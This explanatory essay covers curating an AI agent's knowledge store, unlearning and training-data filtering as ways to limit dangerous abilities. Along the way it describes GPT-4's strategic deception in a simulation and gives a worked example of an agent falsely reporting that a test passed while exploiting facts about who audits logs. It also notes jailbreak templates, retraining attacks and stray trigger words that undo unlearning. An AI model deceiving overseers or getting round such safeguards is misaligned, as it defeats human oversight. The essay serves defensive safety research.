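# Curating an AI agent's external knowledge store to limit dangerous abilities

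## What an agent knows and where it is stored

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model decides what to do next. The model reads a task, picks an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and picks the next action. Some of the knowledge it needs comes from training and is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. It looks up the rest, such as company documents, notes on earlier conversations, advice saved from earlier attempts and instructions for particular jobs. An agent's external knowledge store is all the text outside the model's weights that the agent can look up while working.

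Curation means deciding what enters this store, what stays in it, what is removed and who may read it. People usually curate a store to keep the agent's answers accurate. Curation might also improve safety, because an agent that cannot look up how to do something harmful may be unable to do it. An administrator can delete a document, check that it is gone and restore it if the deletion was a mistake, and nobody can yet do all of that reliably with a fact in a model's weights. But deleting a document may not change much, because the agent may also have the same knowledge in its weights, find it on the open web or work it out in a few steps of reasoning.

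Deception is the hardest case. An agent can deny having done something without looking anything up. But DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that to keep up a deception for weeks, an agent has to keep track of both what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a text scratchpad as without one. GPT-4 is an old model and a scratchpad is a crude form of memory, so the result makes a link between memory and deception plausible but is weak evidence for it.

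### From a model to an agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The text it reads when it answers or acts is its context. The context has a limited size, and its contents disappear when the session ends unless something outside the model saves them.

Engineers call the ordinary software around the model the harness. It works in a loop. The harness places the task in the context, and the model writes either an answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's recent history as a move outward from weights to context to harness. Early projects such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI needed only a model, a loop, a task list, saved memory and web access to keep working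 in a way that no single prompt could.

Zhou and colleagues also hold that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. If they are right, that helps curation, because developers can remove what they added from outside. But removing the store may make a model less reliable at a task without making it unable to do it. A model that succeeds every time with the store may still succeed one time in twenty without it, which could be enough for a dangerous task.

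A compact notation comes from Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, who write an agent as

A = (f, M, T, π)

where f is the model with its weights, M the saved memory and everything derived from it, T the set of tools, and π the policy that governs when the agent reads memory, calls a tool, writes something down or answers. Curation acts on M, and on those tools in T that search the store. It leaves f as it was.

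### One question, followed through

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called AUBench to study how a fact can reach an agent's answer by different routes. It covers 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The authors come from an older benchmark, and because they are made up, they are less likely to appear in a model's ordinary training data. A similar question, about a novelist invented for this page, would be "What did Ines Marrow's father do for a living?"

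The first place an agent's knowledge is stored is the model's weights. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can produce from its weights alone. If the training text covered Marrow well enough, the model can answer a question about it with nothing but the question in its context. No index lists this knowledge, so the practical way to find out whether the model has a fact is to test it. A missing fact is not always obvious. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model that had lost the target fact fabricated an answer instead of refusing.

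With retrieval, the harness searches the store for passages close to the question and copies the best few into the context before the model answers. In AUBench, a memory program called Mem0 keeps short records in a database that indexes them by meaning, and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt without changing the weights. This makes the model's job easier, because it can find the fact that Marrow's father kept a lighthouse in the prompt instead of having to recall it. But Zhou and colleagues note that if the search misses the right record, the system behaves as though it had never stored it.

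With a tool such as web search, the model writes its own query, reads the results and may search again with better terms. AUBench uses a frozen offline copy of 800 pages so that search results are the same in every run. Real agents often use the live web, which the curator of a store cannot control. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) addresses the problem that a model that no longer recalls a fact directly may recover it through web search, database lookup, literature retrieval or code execution, and that the company that releases a model cannot control which tools other people attach to it. It proposes training the model in simulated tool environments and rewarding it for avoiding the forbidden fact. This changes what the model tends to do, but the page containing the answer is still available.

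The last kind of knowledge is whatever the agent saves. If the web search succeeded, the agent may now store several versions of an answer it previously lacked. The conversation goes into a log, a summary of the log goes into memory, the search index gains an entry for the summary, and a profile of the user may now mention an interest in Marrow. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of spread and conclude that deleting the original record is insufficient, because the copies and summaries can still reveal the fact.

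### Four kinds of store

Surveys classify agent memory differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) separates memory in the weights, working memory in the context, and explicit external memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) has families for memory outside the weights, memory within the model, and memory that helps agents improve over time. For curation, who writes the text and what sort of thing it contains matter most, and four kinds are enough to capture those differences. The first three entries below are invented, and the fourth paraphrases a real one.

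| Store | Usual writer | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Document database | People | "Ines Marrow, novelist, born 1961. Her father kept a lighthouse." |
| Conversation memory | The agent's software, from past sessions | "The user is preparing a lecture on Marrow and wants short answers." |
| Lesson library | The agent, after its own attempts | "If a name search returns several people, add a book title and search again." |
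| Skill file | People or agents | A folder on working with PDF documents, with separate instructions for filling in forms |

A document database mostly holds facts, and a conversation memory mostly holds facts about people and past events. The lesson library holds advice on how to proceed. An early system, Reflexion, saved reflective summaries of failed attempts for the agent to use on later ones. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts such records by how abstract they are. Case-based memory keeps the episode nearly raw, strategy-based memory draws a general insight from it, and skill-based memory turns it into something the agent can execute. The lesson library is strategy-based, and its entries are hard to curate by topic. The sample lesson in the table, for example, never mentions Marrow and would help in finding anybody.

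Lesson libraries are also hard to reconcile with one of the few published rules for safe agent memory. DeChant proposes that users should be able to add and delete memories and that agents should not be able to edit them, partly so that an agent cannot improve its reported performance by altering the record. The rule concerns records of past events, whereas a lesson library consists of advice that the agent writes for its own later use.

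Skill files hold saved procedures. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives a PDF skill as an example. At startup, the harness puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context. When a task seems to call for the PDF skill, the model opens the skill's main file. If the task involves a form, the model then opens a second file of form-filling instructions. Anthropic wrote the skill because its model Claude knew a lot about PDFs but had little ability to manipulate them, so here the store supplied an ability that the model lacked.

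The folder also contains a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and Claude can run the script without reading it. Part of the ability is therefore in the store but never enters the model's context, so a curator has to check what the files do as well as what they contain. Deleting the script would have limited effect, because a current model could probably write another.

### Removing knowledge from the model

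Two other methods target the model's weights. One of them, unlearning, changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been trained on the chosen data but keeps its other knowledge, and the developer avoids retraining it from scratch.

Training-data filtering removes chosen material before training. The model then has nothing to unlearn, but the developer must decide what to remove before seeing what the model can do.

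Neither method reliably keeps information from an agent. DeChant observes that researchers cannot yet reliably delete information from weights, that some information they thought they had deleted was recoverable, and that an agent with internet access can find material its developers deliberately left out of training. On this argument, public knowledge, such as anything in a textbook, is hard to keep from an agent by any means, and the agent's own history is the easiest thing to withhold because it exists nowhere else. The same reasoning applies to a company's private documents.

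### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to limit an AI system by limiting its information is older than language-model agents. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set it out in an April 2015 technical report, *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. He assumes that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands how they work internally, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them, and that no full solution to controlling them exists. He proposes separating the ability to learn from the knowledge learned.

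The first step is to have a capable system write the smallest system that can still learn. MDL stands for "minimum description length", a measure of size. In Drexler's notation,

Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system it rewrites, and the third is the standard for success. The rewritten system must be as small as possible while still passing a broad set of tests after suitable teaching. Minimizing size removes whatever is bulky and easy to teach again, such as vocabulary. Infants show that a learner can start without it, and no system, however clever, can guess the words of Chinese or Klingon from general principles.

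The second measure, which Drexler calls knowledge metering, is to control what information the learner receives. Developers teach copies of the empty learner narrow, audited courses of study to produce specialists, for example in proving theorems or designing aircraft. Tasks also carry information about the world, so a third measure, checkpoint and restart, begins each new task from the same saved state, which keeps nothing from the previous task. An agent today restarts in a similar way if its harness saves nothing between sessions.

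Drexler did allow a looser version. The report's appendix sketches an engineering system that is effectively a curated external store. A component named the "curator" stores and indexes designs that are new enough and good enough, so the system accumulates engineering knowledge and little else.

Drexler acknowledges that a policy on what to tell a system must account for what the system can work out for itself, which "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" for informal knowledge of the world. He adds that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because developers could combine harmless specialist systems into one with dangerous abilities.

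Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that information missing from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", will be missing from its outputs. He says inference blurs that boundary only within limits, since nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics without language. This seems right for facts that depend on historical accident, such as names, dates and the contents of a particular file. It is less reassuring for methods, which a capable system may be able to reinvent. Drexler also grants that some useful tasks, such as translation, require knowledge of indefinite scope, so tightly restricting a system's knowledge would make it worse at them.

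The argument depends on the condition "in both training and use", which present agents do not meet. Drexler's learner starts with almost no knowledge, whereas a language model already has a large share of the public written record in its weights. Curating the store therefore controls only what the agent acquires afterwards.

Drexler's 2022 post *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* describes systems closer to today's agents. "QNR" stands for quasilinguistic neural representations, which are networks of linked numerical vectors that would serve the same purpose as sentences. Drexler expected QNR stores to grow out of text stores, and much of his argument also applies to text. Language models hold details such as the first 824 digits of pi in their weights, which he thought was an implausible way to store facts. He expected the neural model to hold common sense and frequently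 used skills, and external stores to hold the large bodies of knowledge. As a sign of this shift, he cited a DeepMind system that performed comparably to GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters by retrieving text from a large corpus.

The 2022 post adds to the 2015 report the idea of a store that people can edit. If many agents rely on the same external store, a correction to it reaches all of them, regardless of their individual training and experience. A later essay, *Large Knowledge Models*, repeats the point that people can add, remove and update stored knowledge without retraining. In both, Drexler mainly aims to make AI systems well informed and easy to correct, though others might use the same design to keep them ignorant. But the 2022 post notes that the weights and the store can hold overlapping content, and that a developer can train a model on a store's contents so that it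 no longer needs to consult the store. In either case, deleting an entry from the store leaves the knowledge in the model.

To measure the effect of curation, an evaluator keeps the model's weights and tools fixed and tests the agent once with the full store and once with the curated one. Each test's result is the highest expected score on the withheld knowledge that any permitted way of using the agent achieves, which Lin and colleagues call recoverability. The evaluator uses the highest score because a determined user needs only one route that works. The effect of curation is how much removing text from the store lowers recoverability.

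## Deciding what to withhold: facts, skills and dispositions

To lower recoverability, curators must first decide which text to remove, and "anything about weapons" or "anything about lying" is too vague to act on. A dangerous ability usually combines facts, meaning particular statements that appear in few documents, with general skills, such as arithmetic or clear explanation, which a model picks up from almost everything in its training data. It may also include a disposition, which is a tendency to act in a certain way, as distinct from knowing how to. Withholding text can work against facts, but its value against skills and dispositions is doubtful.

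### A sorting procedure

A curator can begin by listing the steps the ability involves and noting what the agent would have to know, be able to do and be inclined to do at each step. The curator can then sort these items by asking three questions.

1. Could a capable reader work the item out without the few documents that contain it? If not, treat it as a fact.
2. Does the item also help with most harmless work? If so, it is a skill, and no short list of documents accounts for it.
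3. Would the agent act differently with the same knowledge but under different instructions or pressure? If so, a disposition is involved.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) gives a precise version of the third question. The model answers the same question x in a neutral context c⁻ and in a context c⁺ that adds pressure from a user or a hint of oversight. If the model reliably states a truth in c⁻ and contradicts it in c⁺, the behavior counts as "belief-stable deception". The model has the knowledge in both contexts, so deleting that knowledge would not make it honest.

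The line between facts and skills has some support in how models learn. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and estimated which training documents mattered for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. They scored the influence of a document x on an answer as

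I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

where θ is the model's weights, f measures the probability the model assigns to the answer, L is the training loss on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss. The score approximates how f would change if training had given x slightly more weight.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential of 5 million sampled documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, it almost never appeared in those 500, even when the sample contained it. Instead, a document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others, typically because it showed the procedure in a formula or in code. A curator can therefore hope to find the pages that give a mountain's height, but removing any one page would not stop a model from calculating slopes.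 However, the skills tested were school mathematics, and the lower figure for the larger model hints that facts may also depend less on single documents as models grow.

### A laboratory protocol

A protocol for working with a dangerous microbe is well suited to withholding because much of it consists of facts such as concentrations, temperatures, timings and what went wrong for earlier researchers. People found many of these by trial and error, and a reader who lacks them cannot derive them from general biology. Following the protocol also takes skills, like converting units and planning a week's work, that nobody could sensibly withhold. The agent's willingness to help whoever is asking is a disposition, which safety training addresses separately.

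In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this sort of knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that stands in for more dangerous material. One question asks which mutations consistently appeared in a particular kind of experiment, which is a precise, rare fact. Another asks for a difficulty in a genetic technique and a possible way around it, and a good biologist might reason out the answer. Curators therefore need to sort even a narrow scientific topic item by item. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered such text out of training data, their models had little of the knowledge and showed no observed damage to unrelated abilities. The models could still use the information when it was in their context, so the contents of the store matter a great deal for an agent built on a model like that.

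### Deception, taken apart

Suppose an agent reports that a software test passed when it never ran the test. This deception has four parts of different kinds.

| Part | In the example | Kind | Could a store hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling what others believe | The manager will take a green tick to mean that the test ran | Skill | Only descriptions of it |
| Willingness to mislead | The agent reports success anyway | Disposition | No, but stored text can trigger it |
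| Local facts about who checks what | The auditor reads summaries and never opens the logs | Fact | Yes |
| Tactics that have worked | "Reports with a short explanation drew no questions" | Advice based on past events | Yes |

An agent needs to model other people's beliefs to teach, negotiate or notice that a user has misunderstood something. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, points out that many strategies for evading control need no specific facts, such as persuading a developer to help. It adds that removing the skills behind such strategies may be impossible without damaging the model's general reasoning. Text from which a model could learn deception is also widespread. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) notes that documents from one notorious corporate fraud make up about 0.16%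 of the Pile, a widely used training corpus. Novels and court reports must add far more. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes deception as a natural consequence of growing capability and says that curating training data against it is often prohibitively costly at scale.

Willingness to mislead is a tendency of the model itself, so deleting text from the store cannot remove it, but stored text can trigger it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* produced deceptive answers by using an instruction that made agreeing with the user the assistant's objective, followed by a user who stated a false belief. A saved note such as "this user dislikes being contradicted" might have a similar but milder effect. Deleting the note would remove that trigger but not the tendency. In *The Secret Agenda*, adjusting a model's internal features sometimes changed how it lied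 without stopping it from lying, which suggests that knowing how to deceive and being willing to do so are at least partly separate.

Curation is most useful for withholding local facts. Clymer and colleagues observe that some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowledge of the server's operating system, however capable the attacker is. In the same report, they explain that an AI system hiding a bad goal has to tell good opportunities to misbehave from bad ones. It would use facts about oversight to do this. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a LessWrong post, proposed withholding text about a model's own workings and the countermeasures used to detect misaligned systems. Published research on those subjects may already be in a model's weights, but local details, such as the name of the person who reads the logs on Fridays, are probably available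 to the agent only if somebody has put them in the store.

Saved tactics are a mixed case. A capable model could reinvent the idea of adding a short explanation to a false report, but it could not deduce that the trick had worked on this auditor three times, because that is a fact about past events. Deleting the entry therefore removes more evidence than know-how, and the agent may have to risk being caught to get the evidence back. Clymer and colleagues say that erasing knowledge can give weak to moderate confidence, and that developers must combine it with other arguments.

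### Does removing bad text make a better-behaved model?

The most direct evidence on dispositions comes from filtering training data, and two early studies found that filtering could backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text. They then gave each model safety training, followed by ordinary training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Harmful requests then succeeded 38.8% of the time with the model trained on unfiltered text, and 43.8% with the model trained only on the text their classifier rated safest. Adding versions of harmful passages rewritten to explain the harm lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral education lowered it to 20.0%. They concluded that "Safety is not about censorship". Filtering for the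 safest text also removed much useful text, so the higher rate may not be due entirely to the lack of harmful material.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided that problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant and adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 100, a model trained only on clean data scored 41.4, and one trained with 10% toxic data scored 49.5. After preference training, which trains a model to favor better answers, the clean-data model scored 38.9 and the other scored 27.5. With weak steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes, the scores were 36.3 and 16.3. Li and colleagues found that the model trained with toxic data had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which the later methods could target. The benefit was largest at around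 10% toxic data, and it was under two points with ordinary supervised training.

O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile these results with their own success in biology. They speculate that a model may need exposure to bad behavior to resist it, but only where the target is a propensity, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which needs no precise knowledge. On this hypothesis, filtering can build a robust safeguard against scientific and engineering knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small subset of documents.

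Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical words and phrases from training text, then taught the resulting model to refuse medical questions. It refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. They suggest this happened because the model only had to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is harder to recognize that way, because most of the words in abusive text also appear in the harmless text left after filtering. Lies seem harder still, since a lie can consist entirely of ordinary words.

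### Testing the hypothesis

The hypothesis would be weakened if removing text about a behavior made models less likely to show it, or if models trained without certain facts could still produce them or quickly relearned them. Later studies have reported some results of both kinds.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), including O'Brien, ran the closest test on propensities in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving evaluators. Filtering out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the training data, cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on their main questions and from 40% to 22% on a second set. The strict form of the hypothesis is therefore wrong, because filtering changed a propensity.

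But filtering had a much smaller effect than adding text. When Tice and colleagues left the data unfiltered and added stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the total, misaligned choices on the main questions fell to 9%. After standard safety training, filtering's advantage over no filtering also shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions in the prompt. A model trained on extra stories of AI misbehavior throughout its training ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one, as the work on toxicity would suggest, but models given the same stories only late in training ended up worse. All of these were small models answering questions with two options, so the results don't show whether a model would carry out a deception over weeks.

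Other work also suggests that removing a topic is an imprecise way to change a disposition. In subliminal learning, a model with some quirk generates unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on the data acquires the quirk. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes this happening with data already filtered to remove every explicit or implicit link to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, though only two of five traits transferred strongly. The phenomenon may be narrower than these results suggest, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a resource-efficient method of fine-tuning. It also involves changing the weights, so it matters for an agent's store mainly if a developer later trains a model on what the agent saved.

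Some evidence also goes against the claim about facts. *Under the Influence* (2026) removed the text supporting particular facts from two small training sets, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points. Contrary to the hypothesis, filtering had a larger effect on grammatical abilities. The models knew few facts to begin with and answered multiple-choice questions, which may have hidden some of the loss. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of medical articles to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. But predicting text is easier than answering precise questions, and a model might do it by picking up vocabulary and style.

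The distinction between facts, skills and dispositions is best treated as a matter of degree. Precise facts are the better target for removal, provided that somebody tests whether they are really gone. Adding to what a model reads changes its dispositions more than withholding material does. None of these experiments curated an agent's store, so applying them to one is an inference. Still, they give a reason not to remove everything about deception from a store. An agent that reviews invoices needs to know what fraud looks like, and deleting descriptions of fraud would probably have little effect on the agent's own honesty.

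### Who else needs the text

Dual-use material serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. A protocol that would help an attacker may also help a vaccine laboratory, so withholding such material can hurt legitimate users even when it has been classified correctly. Anthropic reported that it could filter harmful information out of training data without otherwise degrading a model's abilities, but the model becomes less useful to researchers who work on the filtered subject. Filtering can also weaken a model in neighboring subjects. Rathi and Radford's filter for medicine slightly lowered scores in biology. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real rules about acceptable use leave gray areas, which they avoided by using an existing test as their target.

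An external store makes this drawback easier to manage because it can have different rules for different readers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers keep dual-use knowledge in databases that a model may consult only when working for a trusted user. The vaccine laboratory then keeps its protocol, and the safeguard depends on checking who the user is. This works less well for facts about oversight, where the concern is what the agent itself might do with them. An agent assigned to repair the logging software has to know what the logs record, so a company that wants to keep this from its other agents has to give the repair agent a separate store.

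## Checking what the model's weights already know

Giving each agent a separate store achieves little if the model they share already has the contents in its weights. Before deleting anything, a curator should therefore find out what the model can produce without a store.

### The closed-book test

The evaluator empties the store, switches off the tools and asks the model about the material the curator wants to withhold. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses this closed-book design to test models' memory for obscure facts, giving them only the questions and no external tools. In an open-book test, the model answers the same questions with a text containing the answer in its context. The gap between the two scores measures how much the text adds.

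The closed-book score is a floor that no curation of the store can lower. Recoverability counts the best of all permitted ways of using the agent, and asking the model directly is one of them. If R(M) is the agent's recoverability with store M, and R(∅) is its recoverability with no store and no tools, then

R(M) ≥ R(∅)

for every possible M. Suppose an agent answers 90% of a set of questions with its full store and 60% with nothing. Even perfect curation can then lower its recoverability by at most 30 points. Retrieved text sometimes distracts a model and makes its answers worse, but a user who wants the fact can usually tell the agent to ignore the store.

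How much a model knows without the knowledge store depends on the material. It probably knows a lot of textbook biology, but it should know almost nothing about local details such as who reads the logs on Fridays. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing, so evaluators have to compare the result with 25%, not zero.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, an answer with no wrong items counts as complete recall if it contains every correct item and as partial recall if it contains only some of them. Any other answer counts as a failure. This scoring suits a test of reliability but is too strict for a test of safety. An answer that gives two correct temperatures and one wrong one would count as a failure, even though someone in a laboratory could try all three.

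### Why a low score may not mean ignorance

A model may fail a closed-book test because it refuses to answer. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) got around this by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the most probable letter as its answer, regardless of what it wrote. A curator who rents a model over the internet may not be able to see those probabilities.

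Weak prompting is harder to rule out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model stores from those it can recall. To test storage, they showed the model the article up to the answer and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

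They put each question to the model eight times. With g(q) as the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct, a model

- stores a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two storage questions
- knows a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but could not recall immediately. Obscure facts were almost as likely to be in the weights as popular ones, but models were much worse at recalling them, often by more than 25 points.

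A curator needs the looser standard because it also counts facts that the model recalls only with the right prompt. The 95% figure probably does not carry over to dangerous material, because developers train models heavily on Wikipedia, whereas a rare laboratory detail may appear in only one paper. The gap between storing and recalling facts applies more generally, so an evaluator who asks each question once, in one form, with reasoning switched off, will underestimate what the model knows. Supplying background text, reversing the question and offering multiple choices all make the estimate more accurate, though no set of prompts can rule out a better one.

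### How unlearning works

If the model is too capable of dangerous tasks even without the store, curating the store will not help, and someone has to change the model. The developer usually has to do this, because unlearning requires access to the weights. The developer collects a forget set D_f of examples to remove and a retain set D_r of examples to keep, then trains the model to do badly on D_f and well on D_r.

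Lin and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on the fictitious authors in their benchmark. All three start from the ordinary training loss. For a question x with an answer y made up of T tokens,

L(D; θ) = average over D of −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

where p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to each token, given the question and the tokens before it. The loss is high when the model finds the correct answer unlikely. Gradient difference minimizes

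L_GD(θ) = −L(D_f; θ) + L(D_r; θ)

The minus sign makes training lower the probability of the forget answers, while the second term rewards correct answers about everybody else. Using the forget term alone is called gradient ascent. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on a forget answer can always grow, and with enough training the model may stop producing sensible text.

A variant replaces the retain term with a penalty for departing from the original model:

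L_KL(θ) = −L(D_f; θ) + average over D_r of D_KL(p_θ₀ ‖ p_θ)

Here θ₀ is the original weights, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, averaged over positions in the text. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The model therefore has to keep its old behavior on the retain set, including any mistakes.

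Negative preference optimization, or NPO, deals with the missing stopping point. It first measures how much more likely a forget answer has become since training began,

Δ(x, y) = Σₜ [log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log p_θ₀(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)]

and then minimizes

L_NPO(θ) = −(2/β) · average over D_f of log σ(−βΔ(x, y))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a positive constant, set to 0.1 in these experiments. At the start Δ is zero. As the answer becomes less likely, Δ falls, σ(−βΔ) approaches 1 and the loss approaches zero, so the pressure on that answer fades once the model has mostly stopped giving it. With β close to zero the fading disappears and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

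Lin and colleagues unlearned 10 of the 200 authors and gave each model a closed-book test. The scores below are the percentage of word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

| Model and question set | Original model | Gradient difference | KL variant | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, forget | 49.8 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retain | 50.2 | 48.7 | 50.4 | 34.4 |
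| Qwen3-8B, forget | 43.6 | 20.9 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, retain | 43.4 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 24.7 |

Wherever the forget score fell a lot, the retain score fell too. The KL variant barely changed Llama but badly damaged Qwen, so a developer cannot assume that a method tuned on one model will work on another. The effect also varied by kind of fact. NPO on Qwen cut the score for authors' names from 51.0 to 1.7, but for their parents' professions only from 46.1 to 31.0. These exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from 10 and 20 questions and a fluent wrong answer can share many words with the right one. Still, a curator told that a model has "unlearned" a person should ask which facts the developer tested.

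### Changing the model's internal activity

Other methods work on the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads. The best known is RMU ("representation misdirection for unlearning"). Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*. The developer picks a layer and a random direction. Training then pushes the activations for forget-set text toward that direction, while a second loss term keeps the activations for other text near their original values. When the topic comes up, the later layers receive something close to noise, so the model cannot use what it has stored.

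Circuit breaking, a related method, trains the model so that its activations on unwanted content are at right angles to the directions that used to represent that content, which disrupts the answer. Because the disruption depends on the topic and not on where the words came from, it may also have some effect when the answer is in the context.

Dang and colleagues found that after a model has unlearned through scrambling, a single ordinary word from the forget set can make it misbehave on a harmless question. They compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker trains into a model, though here the developer installs it by accident. Adding small random noise to the activations for harmless text during training made models less sensitive to such words. An agent that retrieves long documents will often encounter these words, so a curator who switches to an unlearned model should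 also test it on permitted topics.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method that doesn't change the model's weights. The method sorts the texts to be forgotten into clusters by meaning and records the model's average activations for each cluster at an early layer. A small separate program then compares each incoming question with the clusters. If no cluster is similar enough, the model runs as usual. Otherwise, the method turns the model's activations away from the matching cluster's direction, keeping their overall size the same so that later layers still function.

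They tested this on WMDP-Cyber, the computer-security counterpart of WMDP-Bio, with a model called Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, it fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU scored 28.20% on WMDP-Cyber and 57.50% on MMLU. Both methods look good, but the original model scored only 18 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber, so there was not much knowledge to suppress.

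Turani and colleagues say that the knowledge stays in the weights. Anyone who can delete the stored directions gets the original model back. The directions also need protection because they come from the forbidden texts. The method also depends on recognizing the question. Putting questions about fictitious authors into standard jailbreak templates (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) lowered the share that triggered the redirection from 86% to 74%, though the answers mostly stayed suppressed. The method suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and can add or withdraw a topic much as it would edit a document store.

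### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a precise meaning to the difference between hiding knowledge and removing it. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning had truly removed the answer (1948), the final weights would look no different in a world where the answer was 1949. In symbols,

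I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells nothing about the other. If the weights still depend on the answer, someone may find a way to read it out.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They unlearned a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and divided the set into five parts of 157 facts. They retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. Learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, so any improvement on the fifth part must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. Their measure was

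recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

When unlearning was mild enough to preserve Llama 3 8B's other abilities, the recovery rate for facts the model had learned in its original training was at least 88% with all three methods tested, which included RMU and gradient difference. On the historical dates, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%.

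The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra round of training. After unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Their warning applies to the benchmark of fictitious authors, because models have to learn about them in the same way.

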